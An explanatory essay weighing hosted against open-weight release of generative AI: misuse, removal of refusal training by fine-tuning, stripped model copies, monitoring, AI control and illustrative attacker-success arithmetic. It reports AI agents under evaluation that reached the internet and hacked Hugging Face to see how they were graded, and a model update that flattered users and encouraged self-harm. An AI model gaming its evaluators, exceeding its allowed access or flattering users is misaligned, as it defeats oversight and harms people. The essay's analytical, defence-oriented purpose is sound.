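# Can responsible use keep the risks of generative AI manageable when anyone can use it?

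## Who can use a model, on what terms, and what can go wrong

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or other material in response to an instruction. Its core is a model, which consists largely of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the output is good enough to use. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and let people use the model through an app or a programming interface (an API). The provider of such a hosted model can monitor how people use it, refuse a request or close an account. Other developers publish the weights, and anyone can then download, run and alter the model, which is called an open-weight model.

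People disagree about how much this difference matters for safety. Some hold that the risk depends mainly on how an organisation uses a system, so assessment and safeguards can keep it manageable. Others reply that once a capable model is openly available, careful users no longer determine the level of risk, because malicious users can use the model however they like. A third group expects wide access to help defenders more than attackers.

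Suppose a hospital and a stranger download the same open-weight language model. The hospital wants help writing letters and summaries, and it prefers an open-weight model because patients' notes then never leave its own computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists that control over sensitive data among the benefits of open weights. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) have issued joint guidance on using such tools. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*, a health system should ask the vendor how it validated the tool and looked for bias, find out whether it can repeat the validation locally, name the people responsible for monitoring, and keep testing. So the hospital tries the assistant on old records, uses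 it only for drafting, and requires a doctor to read each draft before it goes out.

The stranger runs a copy at home, anonymously, after further training (fine-tuning) that removed its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Nobody else reads the output. Such altered copies are common. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes numerous open-weight models that people have fine-tuned to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

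The hospital's precautions may bring the danger to its patients close to zero, but they have no effect on the copy of the model in the stranger's house, so the danger from the stranger stays the same. How manageable the risks of generative AI are therefore depends on how much of the total risk arises in places like the hospital, where somebody answerable sets the terms, and how much arises in places like the house. It also depends on whether anyone else can make up for the missing checks, such as the developer before release or the stranger's targets afterwards.

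### Three decisions behind the word "deployment"

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using the word "deployment" for decisions made by three different parties. A developer decides how to release a model. A deployer, the organization that uses the model in a product or workplace, decides which task to give it and what checks to run. A user decides what to ask for and what to do with the answer.

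California and EU law use "deploy" differently. In California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the most advanced models, it means making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation. That decision belongs to the AI company that developed the model. The EU's AI Act defines a "deployer" as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, such as a hospital (European Commission, *Article 3*). Someone who runs a private copy for personal use fits neither definition well, because they make nothing available to a third party and the EU definition excludes personal, non-professional activity.

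Bengio and colleagues avoid some of this trouble by separating system deployment, which means putting a model into real-world use with its tools and interfaces, from model release, which means giving others access to the underlying model. A developer can release a model without ever deploying it.

The division of labour also divides knowledge. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a supply chain in which developers know the limitations and known failures of their models but not how people will use them. Several deployers may stand between the developer and the user, and no single actor sees the whole chain. The hospital has practical remedies, such as questioning its vendor. In the stranger's case, one person picks the task, gives the instructions and, by fine-tuning the model, has also taken over part of the developer's job.

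"Responsible use" usually refers to how deployers and users behave. The hospital guidance is typical in that its stated subject is responsible deployment and use by healthcare organisations. "Unrestricted public use" usually refers to the absence of limits set by the developer at release. Both phrases can apply to the same model at the same time. A good safety record in hospitals is evidence about deployers, but very little evidence about the effects of releasing a model without limits.

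### The range of access

Developers can release a model at several levels between fully closed and fully open. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels, based on systems announced between 2018 and 2022: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open, which adds the training data and code. More open release makes outside audits and community research easier but control harder. OpenAI used staged release for its language model GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four sizes over nine months and studying possible harms in between. Stability AI also planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, hosting it first and releasing the weights later, but somebody leaked the weights after 12 days.

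A position on this range affects misuse mainly by determining which safeguards are possible, and that depends on where each safeguard operates. Some are in the model's weights, because the developer filtered dangerous material out of the training data or trained the model to refuse certain requests. Others run alongside the model on the provider's computers, including monitoring, caps on the number of requests, and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read requests or answers and block those that look dangerous. Others apply to the user, such as identity checks, regional blocks and bans. Five positions on the range cover most current practice.

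| Form of access | Who can use the model | Safeguards that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Internal only | The developer's own staff | All of them, so long as nobody steals the weights |
| Vetted access | People or organisations whose identity and purpose the developer has checked | Identity checks and contracts; also monitoring and withdrawal of access if the model stays hosted |
| Hosted with safeguards | Anyone who can open an account | Refusal training, classifiers, monitoring, request caps, bans, and fixes that reach every user at once |
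| Hosted with few safeguards | Anyone who can open an account | The same ones, but the provider leaves most of them off |
| Open-weight | Anyone who can download and run the weights | Data filtering and refusal training before release, licence terms, platform rules, and whatever the person running the copy chooses to keep |

Internal use also carries risk. The AGORA text of SB 53 requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models in-house and to explain how they protect unreleased weights. Theft of the weights would let a stranger run a closed model that nobody had decided to release, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

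A developer can offer the same model to different users on different terms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products with the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. The abilities that worry people most are available only through Mythos, which organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for through a verification programme.

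Vetting can also govern downloads. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers of models above a defined safety threshold grant downloads only to credentialed researchers, much as the UK Biobank does with medical data. Such gating is still a barrier, but Solaiman had already called it unreliable as a technical control on downloadable systems, since an approved researcher can send the weights to someone else. If a vetted user turns out to be dishonest, a provider can withdraw access to a hosted model but not to weights the user has already downloaded.

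A provider that hosts a model can restrict its use, but may choose not to. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider can authenticate, limit and block API users, but that customers who fine-tune a hosted model can override its guardrails, sometimes unintentionally. Easy interfaces make models accessible to more people, including malicious people with few technical skills. Third parties also host open-weight models, as several companies did with Meta's Llama 3.1, and the developer may then have little say in the customer's terms of use. *Beyond Release* concludes that open-weight and closed-weight release may both fail to deal fully with misuse.

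The law still applies to people who use open-weight models, so fraud with a downloaded model is still fraud. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can also take down models that people have modified for harm. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual offenders, though not to determined ones. Developers attach licences to their models too, but these are a weaker tool. *Beyond the Binary* cites the allegation that Meta's models were used for military purposes that their licence expressly forbade, and concludes that legal terms give little practical security once the weights are public.

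Hardware also limits who can use a model. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish availability, meaning that a component has been released, from access, meaning that a given person has the equipment, skill and software to use it. They estimated in early 2025 that running the largest Llama 3.1 model locally took at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. Someone with only a laptop could rent computers from a cloud company instead, but that would create an account that somebody can inspect. It is easier to stay anonymous by running a small model at home, such as a small version of DeepSeek's reasoning model.

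Open models used to be fairly limited because they were small. Among the releases that Solaiman surveyed, language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open and more powerful ones closed. That pattern has weakened. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that advanced open-weight models are only several months behind the leading proprietary ones.

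### Misuse, accidents and harms spread across society

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use, or misuse, is deliberate and includes scams, blackmail, sexual images made without the subject's consent, cyberattacks and, in the most extreme cases, help with biological or chemical weapons. The EU's phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is broader. The European Commission's text applies it to any use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour, so it would probably cover a nurse who in good faith asks the letter-writing assistant for a drug dose. In the debate over open models, "misuse" nearly always implies intent to harm.

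The hospital worries about malfunctions. The assistant might invent a diagnosis or give misleading advice, and a tired doctor might sign the letter. Psychologists call this automation bias, a readiness to trust a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Bengio and colleagues also include among malfunctions the possibility that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, which is a much larger worry and has its own literature.

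Harms spread across society have no single culprit. Employers may hire fewer junior writers, people who lean on AI tools may get worse at thinking critically, and a small share of those who use companion apps show more loneliness. (EU law uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models.)

The debate about access is mainly about misuse. Advice, training and liability can help prevent accidents because the people able to prevent them also have a motive to do so. No hospital, for example, wants to send out a wrong dose. But advice won't stop someone who controls a copy of a model and intends to do harm with it. The debate is less about jobs and habits of thought, because a popular hosted service can change these as much as a downloaded model can.

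Open release also affects accidents. Companies that build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, and the developer cannot make them install a correction, whereas a hosted provider can quickly correct the model for everyone. But companies that learn of a flaw usually want the correction.

### What would count as manageable

The European Commission's text defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The definition doesn't set how much risk is tolerable, so calling risk "manageable" requires a separate standard. People in this debate rely on at least three, often without saying which. Suppose the stranger uses the altered copy to write fraudulent emails that appear to come from a bank.

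By one standard, a model is acceptable if it leaves people no worse off than existing tools do. The e-mails would then count against the model only to the extent that they go beyond what a swindler could produce without it. Specialists call this difference marginal risk. SB 53 contains a legal version of this standard for catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. In the AGORA text, the definition excludes dangers from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broad, general-purpose AI model. If foundation models counted as sources, each developer could point to the previous developer's model as the existing tool, and the baseline would rise with every release.

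A stricter standard is whether someone can detect the harm and reverse it. The provider of a hosted model might notice a customer producing hundreds of near-identical bank letters and close the account. When someone runs a model at home, no provider is watching, so it falls to the victims or their banks to detect the misuse, and the developer cannot recall weights that are already public. Even with a hosted model, closing the account does not undo the harm already done. A bank can sometimes refund a transfer, but death is irreversible, so the most severe misuse fails this standard wherever the model runs, unless someone catches it beforehand.

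The most permissive of the three accepts a model if its benefits outweigh its losses overall. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reason this way in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, classing each effect of open models on research, security, equity and society at large as a net gain or a net loss. They count it as a loss that nobody can roll back an open model. They still conclude that the benefits are greater, and they want the law to punish improper use without holding developers liable for it, unless the developers built the model to encourage misuse. They noted that open models were weaker than closed ones at the time, but they extended the argument to far more capable systems. Bengio and colleagues are more guarded. They say that when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk the people deciding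 will tolerate.

Adding up gains and losses also hides who gains and who loses. The hospital's doctors save an hour a day, while a pensioner who has never used the model loses her savings to a fraudulent letter written with the stranger's copy. The total may well be positive, but she could reasonably object that she never agreed to the exchange.

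## The case that risk depends on how a system is deployed

The text of the stranger's fraudulent bank email may contain nothing objectionable. It mentions a deadline and includes a link for the customer to click, as real banks' emails sometimes do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor used emails of this kind to make the best-known case that safety depends on the setting in which people use a model. Their essay, *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), appeared in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil.

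Narayanan and Kapoor objected to the widespread assumption that a model is safe or unsafe in itself. They argued that, with a few exceptions, questions about safety are meaningless without a particular context of use. Companies rely on the assumption when they pay people to attack a model before release (red teaming). Policymakers rely on it when they pick an amount of training computation, usually 10²⁶ operations, above which a model counts as risky enough to regulate. Narayanan and Kapoor expected limited results from both practices.

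### Why a model cannot recognise a phishing email

Phishing means sending a message that tricks its reader into opening a malicious web page or file. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to one person using public information. Training a model to refuse is difficult because the text of a phishing email reads like an ordinary email. It might say that a project has an urgent deadline and the recipient needs to open an attachment. The malicious part is in the attachment or on the linked page, which the model cannot access.

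A swindler who asks a model to write a deadline reminder can leave out what it is for. If the developer lets the model write such reminders, some will be used for fraud. Refusing them all would also turn away marketers, project managers and everyone else who has to chase people about deadlines. A more intelligent model wouldn't help much, because the swindler's purpose isn't in the request, and even a brilliant human secretary couldn't detect it if the same instruction came by post from a stranger.

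This argument differs from the common complaint that safeguards are easy to break. Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers might eventually fix jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model past its safeguards. But a swindler who asks for a deadline reminder needs no jailbreak, because developers want the model to write such reminders.

They found the same pattern elsewhere. A model can't detect whether an essay question is homework. A propagandist can use a model that never states a falsehood by asking it for accurate summaries of news stories and adding the misleading context afterwards. They cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false information did. A would-be bioterrorist would mostly ask about synthetic biology in general, so to be sure of giving no help, a developer would have to make the model refuse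 all bioengineering questions.

If the model can't tell malicious uses from legitimate ones, a defence closer to the victim has to. An email scanner, for example, can check the link against a list of known malicious addresses. It has the information that the model lacked, and it also works on emails written by people. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted most defences against misuse to be like this one, placed where attackers use the model's output. In biology, the equivalent would be a check on orders of DNA or laboratory equipment. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* points out that such a check plausibly depends much less on whether the models in circulation are open or closed.

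One of their three further recommendations was that anyone considering a release should assess its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a baseline that includes existing models. They and a larger group of researchers had already applied that test to open models. They found that the models added little risk in the automated detection of software vulnerabilities, but a substantial amount in the making of sexual images without the subject's consent.

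They also wanted red teams to find out what the latest models newly allow attackers to do, rather than whether anyone can misuse a model, since the answer to that is always yes. A red team could test, for instance, whether a model can run a whole cyberattack, from the first scan of social media to hiding the traces, so that defenders hear about it early. Outsiders should lead this work because developers have a reason not to look. A developer that tries to build the most powerful attack tool it can, and succeeds, has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a model that attackers can use.

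Narayanan and Kapoor saw a notable advantage in hosted models, so their essay is not a general defence of open release. The provider of a hosted model can look back over an account and identify malicious use. This is much easier than judging one request at a time, because the analyst may have hundreds of requests to read and sometimes knows of a past attack that shows what they were for. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted anyone who hosts a model for others, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They added that developers had published too little for outsiders to know how well such monitoring worked.

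### The safety engineer's argument

Safety engineers reached a similar position decades earlier by another route. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, date safety engineering to around 1950, when space flight and some military technology brought new risks. An engineer starts from a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump delivering a drug at the wrong rate. The engineer then works back to the failures that could cause it, such as a sticking valve, and adds controls until the remaining risk is acceptable. The result is often a safety case, which sets out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to do a particular job in a particular kind of place, so engineers can't write one without specifying the setting.

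Their main example is a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so the engineers limit the force it can apply and pay particular attention to its control software. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they come near. Certifying the robot for one building would therefore provide little evidence that it is safe in the other.

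McDermid and colleagues call this kind of assessment "downstream" safety. They use "upstream" safety for the capability testing, red teaming and guardrails that AI developers apply to a general-purpose model before anyone knows its eventual applications. Google DeepMind, for example, has defined levels of ability in areas such as biology and cyberattack at which a model may pose heightened risk. Downstream engineers don't class these abilities as hazards, because they can't tell whether an ability is harmful without knowing the application. An ability to act autonomously might cause harm, or it might be used to produce pictures of cats or find markers for cancer.

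*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites a well-known example from health care, in which a tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Some people who study how AI might escape human control altogether also think that risk depends on how a system is deployed. The first lesson of *Engineering a Safer World*, by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute, is that "safety is a system property".

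This is very good advice for the hospital with its letter-writing assistant, but it applies less well to misuse. Safety engineers usually need to see the design, and in many sectors a regulator approves the safety case before the system goes into service. Both conditions depend on an operator who wants approval, and a swindler doesn't write a safety case.

One of the engineers' own examples also supports assessing a model before its uses are known. Some standards allow a company to assess a component "out of context", without knowing what it will go into. One of the three had advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A car might have one on each wheel, one at the back and two at the front, or some at the rear only. Analysing every possible arrangement was harder than analysing one actual car, which is a good reason to assess in context when the context is available. But the developer of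 an open-weight model is like a motor company that can't find out which cars its motors will end up in and can't recall any of them. The upstream assessment is still necessary, even though it is difficult, because the developer will have no later chance to make one.

McDermid and colleagues don't dismiss upstream work either, and they want the two communities to borrow from each other. Engineers have methods for finding common mode failures, in which several systems fail in the same way at once. The researchers suggest these methods might help to assess guardrails, since three guardrails with a shared weakness may give little more protection than one.

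### Which measures belong in the model

In May 2024, Cullen O'Keefe answered Narayanan and Kapoor with a post called "AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property" in *Jural Networks*, his newsletter on AI and law. He accepted a number of their points but objected to the blanket statement that AI safety is not a model property. He argued that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and that it takes skill to work out which is best for a given risk.

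The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that defences must "primarily" be outside the model, but that red teaming and alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) were not useless. They had also allowed exceptions for content that is a problem however it is used, such as sexual images of children. The two sides therefore disagree about how many dangerous requests are like the email and how many are like these exceptions.

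Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay first listed sexual images made without consent among the exceptions, but they corrected it after a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the person pictured has consented. By their own argument, that puts the images in the same category as the email. They still thought it worthwhile for a developer to make a model refuse all nudes, whereas refusing all emails would be hard to justify. They explained the difference by comparing the harm of refusing an innocent request with the harm of granting a harmful one. This comparison is a better test than whether the model has the context, and it can be worked through with numbers.

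Suppose one in every thousand requests for a deadline reminder email comes from a swindler, and that each email the swindler gets causes $50 of losses on average. Refusing all thousand requests prevents $50 of losses and deprives 999 other people of an email. If the email is worth more than about five cents to each of them, the model should write it. Now suppose one in every thousand people who ask for complete instructions for making a pathogen spread more easily is malicious, and that the answer raises that person's chance of killing 100,000 people by one in ten thousand. Answering all thousand requests would then cause ten expected deaths, and no amount of time saved for the other 999 people could make up for that.

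The figures are invented, but they show that not knowing the user's purpose doesn't by itself determine whether a model should help. In both cases, the model has equally little information about the person asking, and the share of malicious users is the same. The answers differ because the harm in the second case is so large, and because few people have a legitimate need for the full instructions from an anonymous chat service. O'Keefe is right about requests of that sort, and building refusal into a model is sensible for them.

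The risk depends on how much a model's answer improves an attacker's chances. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that it added little, because the information was already on the internet and the hard part was the practical work of getting the materials, keeping cells alive in the laboratory, and spreading the result. That argument is weaker now that models can help with the practical work. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes current models that can troubleshoot a technical project and walk an inexperienced user through problems as they come up.

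Their point about general questions has held up better. An attacker who can't get the full instructions can ask about parts of the project separately, such as how to culture a cell line or why a sample keeps dying, and each question looks like one a student might ask. A refusal slows the attacker down and makes success depend more on knowing what to ask. That may stop a novice but will do less against a trained biologist.

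A developer can also change the model itself instead of relying on it to judge users. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained on data from which researchers had removed text on dual-use biology, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. The models did poorly on tests used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, and their general abilities did not suffer. The argument from missing context doesn't apply to this measure, because filtering works without identifying who is asking. However, it also prevents biologists with legitimate purposes from getting the knowledge from the model.

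Most requests fall between the clearly harmless, such as help with an email, and the clearly dangerous, such as help with a weapon. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, accepts that the same answer can be harmless or harmful depending on who asked and why, but proposes that providers verify users and give dual-use answers only to those who qualify. A virologist would then get help that an anonymous account would not. The proposal is high-level, and it needs a provider who can check identities, so it fits hosted models best. But it shows that providers lack context about their users partly because of how they sell access.

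Developers have backed both technical safeguards and measures in wider society. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, sets out technical safeguards against biological misuse in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) and stresses the need for societal measures to complement them.

### What the holders of this view say now

By 2026 the most worrying incidents involved no malicious user. OpenAI was evaluating hundreds of AI agents, which are models that carry out computer tasks on their own, when the agents got access to the internet and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to find out how the evaluation was grading them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discussed this and similar cases in September. Many AI safety researchers saw a failure of alignment, while many security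 specialists thought the company had neglected basic precautions.

Kapoor and Narayanan mostly sided with the security specialists. They thought that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and that extra money would do more good in AI control than in alignment. AI control means restricting and monitoring what an agent can do, whatever its inclinations. This extends the 2024 argument to agents, by placing protections around the model, where they don't depend on its judgement. But Kapoor and Narayanan considered control an unsolved problem, and called for research on more capable agents, usable tools based on existing methods, and changes inside companies so that staff adopt the tools. They also wanted the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

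They acknowledged that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. They now consider it plausible that AI agents will upset the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity. They say nobody can yet be certain of this, but they want urgent action. Their view has changed considerably since 2024, when they cited low marginal risk from open models in finding vulnerabilities.

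The second of these admissions matters most for this view. The incident supports the claim that safety depends on the setting, since the same agents could not have reached Hugging Face without a route to the internet. But it also casts doubt on whether the people who control the setting will make it safe. OpenAI had access to every safeguard, expert staff and a strong interest in avoiding embarrassment, and it still did not take adequate precautions. Anyone who expects responsible deployment to keep risks manageable has to explain why a firm with less expertise would do better.

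In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, with Rishi Bommasani, announced a non-profit research organisation called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour a broad set of defences of which alignment is only one, and want resilience, the most neglected, to become central. They say they are working on protections beyond aligning models and keeping them out of the wrong hands because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

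The most careful proponents of this view expect some users to be irresponsible, so they rely on the email scanner and its equivalents in other fields rather than on responsible use to keep everyone safe. A malicious person who downloads a model deploys it himself, and the people he might attack have to protect themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2024 that such defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society". They thought that developers, who profit from the beneficial uses, had a moral duty to bear some of the cost of the harmful ones, but that there was no legal way to make them do so. The liability they proposed in September 2026 would cover a company's own agents, but would not obviously help a bank or a pensioner who has to guard against a stranger's copy of a model.

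## The case that open availability empowers bad actors

Kapoor and Narayanan are preparing for a world in which highly capable models remain widely available, but other researchers think developers should hold some of those models back. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued this early, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that open release had until then brought large net benefits for most software and AI. But they argued that the risks of some models likely to arrive soon could be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits, and that developers shouldn't open such models, "at least not initially".

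Proponents argue that malicious users of an open-weight model deploy it themselves, so they can drop every safeguard. They add that nobody can undo a release or monitor private copies. They also argue that a few users can do great harm, so good conduct by the majority doesn't limit the total harm.

Some publishers of open-weight models accept much of this argument. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models, wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with the safety organisation Concordia AI. The framework describes the risks of openness as "distinct, irreversible".

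### The user as his own deployer

The stranger decides how his copy runs, just as the hospital does for its assistant, and he can run it without any checks, including the filters and classifiers that a provider would use. Seger and colleagues noted that a user could remove the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code.

Refusal training is in the weights and takes more work to remove, but often not much more. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, put harmful requests to 27 models for *Guardrails Under Test*, published in July 2026. Two of the models, whose safety training had already been removed, complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Research may make open models harder to alter, but in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026)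 expect that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards.

In the same test, the two safest models were Anthropic's hosted Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi with its safety training intact. An open-weight model may therefore refuse harmful requests as reliably as a hosted one when its developer releases it, but each user can then decide whether their copy keeps refusing.

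A user can also add abilities to an open-weight model. Seger and colleagues thought this was harder than removing a filter, since it takes suitable training data, computing power and roughly the knowledge of a graduate course in machine learning. Tse and colleagues conclude that a developer should judge an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced attacker could do with it after further training. By contrast, a developer can judge a hosted model with its safeguards running.

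### Release without recall

Casper and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. A developer can publish a corrected version, but Seger and colleagues point out that a malicious user who benefits from a flaw has every reason not to install the correction.

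Z.AI was fairly careful with its model GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, the company had vetted security partners evaluate it first, then widened access through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Altered copies appeared anyway. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in early October Hugging Face took down a copy that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks. Another by the same maker was still there in November.

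A decision to release a model has to remain a good one for years, while other people find better ways to fine-tune the model and connect it to new tools. Barnett (2026) similarly argues in *The Closing Window* that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI if developers release catastrophically dangerous models while hardware spreads and algorithms improve, and that governments may not notice when this happens.

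However, whether an irreversible release does harm depends on how dangerous the model is given the defences people have at the time, and those defences can improve while the published weights stay the same. GPT-2, for example, has been public since 2019, and nobody needs to recall it. Seger and colleagues wrote "at least not initially" partly because they expected some models to become safe to open once society had prepared for them. A delay can be worth having even if release is inevitable, provided that defenders use the time.

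### Copies that nobody watches

When someone runs a private copy of a model, the developer has no record of how it is used, so it never learns which requests were dangerous or what to test for next time. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for indirect signs, such as abuse of comparable hosted models and altered copies on public platforms. These signs may show what interests attackers, but they won't identify a person misusing a private copy.

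The lack of monitoring also makes this view hard to test. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) connect powerful open-weight models with many misuse incidents, but nobody knows how many other incidents involved a private copy that left no trace. The harm may still be visible even if nobody finds out which model was involved.

### When a few users are enough

If a million people use an open-weight model and 99.99% of them are honest, 100 are not. Training the honest users better would prevent accidents, but it would have no effect on the other 100.

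How much the 100 matter depends on the harm each can do. If each steals $10,000 a year with the model's help, the losses average a dollar per user, which the model's benefits could easily exceed. If one of them can start an epidemic, the honesty of everyone else does not prevent it. This premise is therefore much stronger for weapons and attacks on infrastructure than for ordinary fraud.

The case also depends on how capable the models are. Seger and colleagues were mainly concerned with extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and they conceded in 2023 that models were arguably not yet capable of causing it. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October 2026, notes that leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major terrorist attack with AI help as a credible concern. Such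 an attack may still be unlikely. In November, Lopez Conte (2026) warned in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* that policy had not kept up with the spread of open-source AI among malicious non-state groups.

### The attacker's best available tool

An attacker uses whichever model gives him the best chance of success, which depends on both the model's ability and whether it answers his requests.

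An attacker with one attempt at a harmful task might choose a weaker open-weight model over a stronger hosted one because he can remove its safeguards. For example, the hosted model might succeed 60% of the time when it answers, but its safeguards might let through only 5% of such requests. His chance of success would then be 5% of 60%, or 3%. With an open-weight model that is half as good and has no safeguards left, his chance would be 30%.

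If the hosted provider improves its safeguards until they let through only 1%, the attacker's chance of success with the hosted model falls from 3% to 0.6%. His actual chance stays at 30%, because he wasn't going to use the hosted model anyway. The average across the two models still falls from 16.5% to 15.3%, so it is a misleading measure of progress.

The hosted model's safeguards help, since without them the bad actor would use that model and succeed 60% of the time. Blocking half of his requests cuts his chance to 30%. Blocking more would not lower it further, because he can also succeed 30% of the time with the open-weight model, even though it is far from the best model in the world.

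The example fails if the open-weight model can't do the task at all. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined the hacking skills of Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3, shortly before the company published its weights (UK AISI and CAISI, *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One test had 41 tasks based on flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards switched off, did so on an average of 20 tasks, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. An attacker who needs that ability can't get it from Kimi K3, so the safeguards on hosted models matter a great deal in his case.

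This protection may not last. Stokel-Walker reports that in September Anthropic found GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. The two tests differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that open-weight models are starting to manage such tasks.

Repeated attempts also change the result. Suppose the safeguards fail at random, but each model either can or can't do this particular task, with the same 60% and 30% chances as before. The attacker then gains nothing by asking the open-weight model again, but each new request to the hosted model gives him another chance to get past the safeguards. After 14 attempts, he will more likely than not have got past them at least once, and his overall chance of success is about 31%, slightly better than with the open-weight model. Better safeguards on the hosted model do help against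 a patient attacker. If they let through 1% of requests instead of 5%, he needs 69 attempts to reach the same odds, which gives the provider many more opportunities to notice him and close the account.

The attacker may also be unable to run the open-weight model. If only one in ten people like him could get it working, the average chance of success with it would be 3%, no better than with the hosted model.

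### Who can actually run an altered model

Many offenders have little technical skill and use whatever is easiest, usually a hosted chatbot. Bengio and colleagues agree that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, but say the concern is highly motivated malicious actors.

Suppose 100 attackers make one attempt each, with the success rates from the first version of the example. Ninety only ever use the hosted model, and ten can run the open-weight one. The ninety succeed about 2.7 times and the ten succeed three times, for a total of about 5.7. If the hosted model had no safeguards, all 100 would use it and succeed 60 times. The hosted safeguards therefore prevent about nine tenths of the successful attacks, even with a capable open-weight model in circulation. But more than half of the remaining successes come from the ten attackers who can avoid the safeguards, and no improvement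 to the hosted model can bring the total below three.

The number who can avoid them isn't fixed. Tse and colleagues divide users into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like a developer's own. They point out that once a professional team has stripped a model and published the result, ordinary users can simply download it. In July 2026, Stokel-Walker reports, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. If such copies meant that 50 of the 100 attackers could use the open-weight model, the total would rise from 5.7 successes to 16.5. (Many people download these copies for harmless reasons. The developer of one popular tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that it just makes a model answer.)

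Hardware is a harder obstacle to overcome, because someone who downloads an altered copy still needs computers that can run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* (Dugan, 2026) explains that all of them have to be held in memory even though the model uses only a small share at a time. According to the cloud company Northflank, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for serving the model to customers. These would cost at least $1.6 million at the $25,000 apiece that Solaiman and colleagues assumed for an earlier model.

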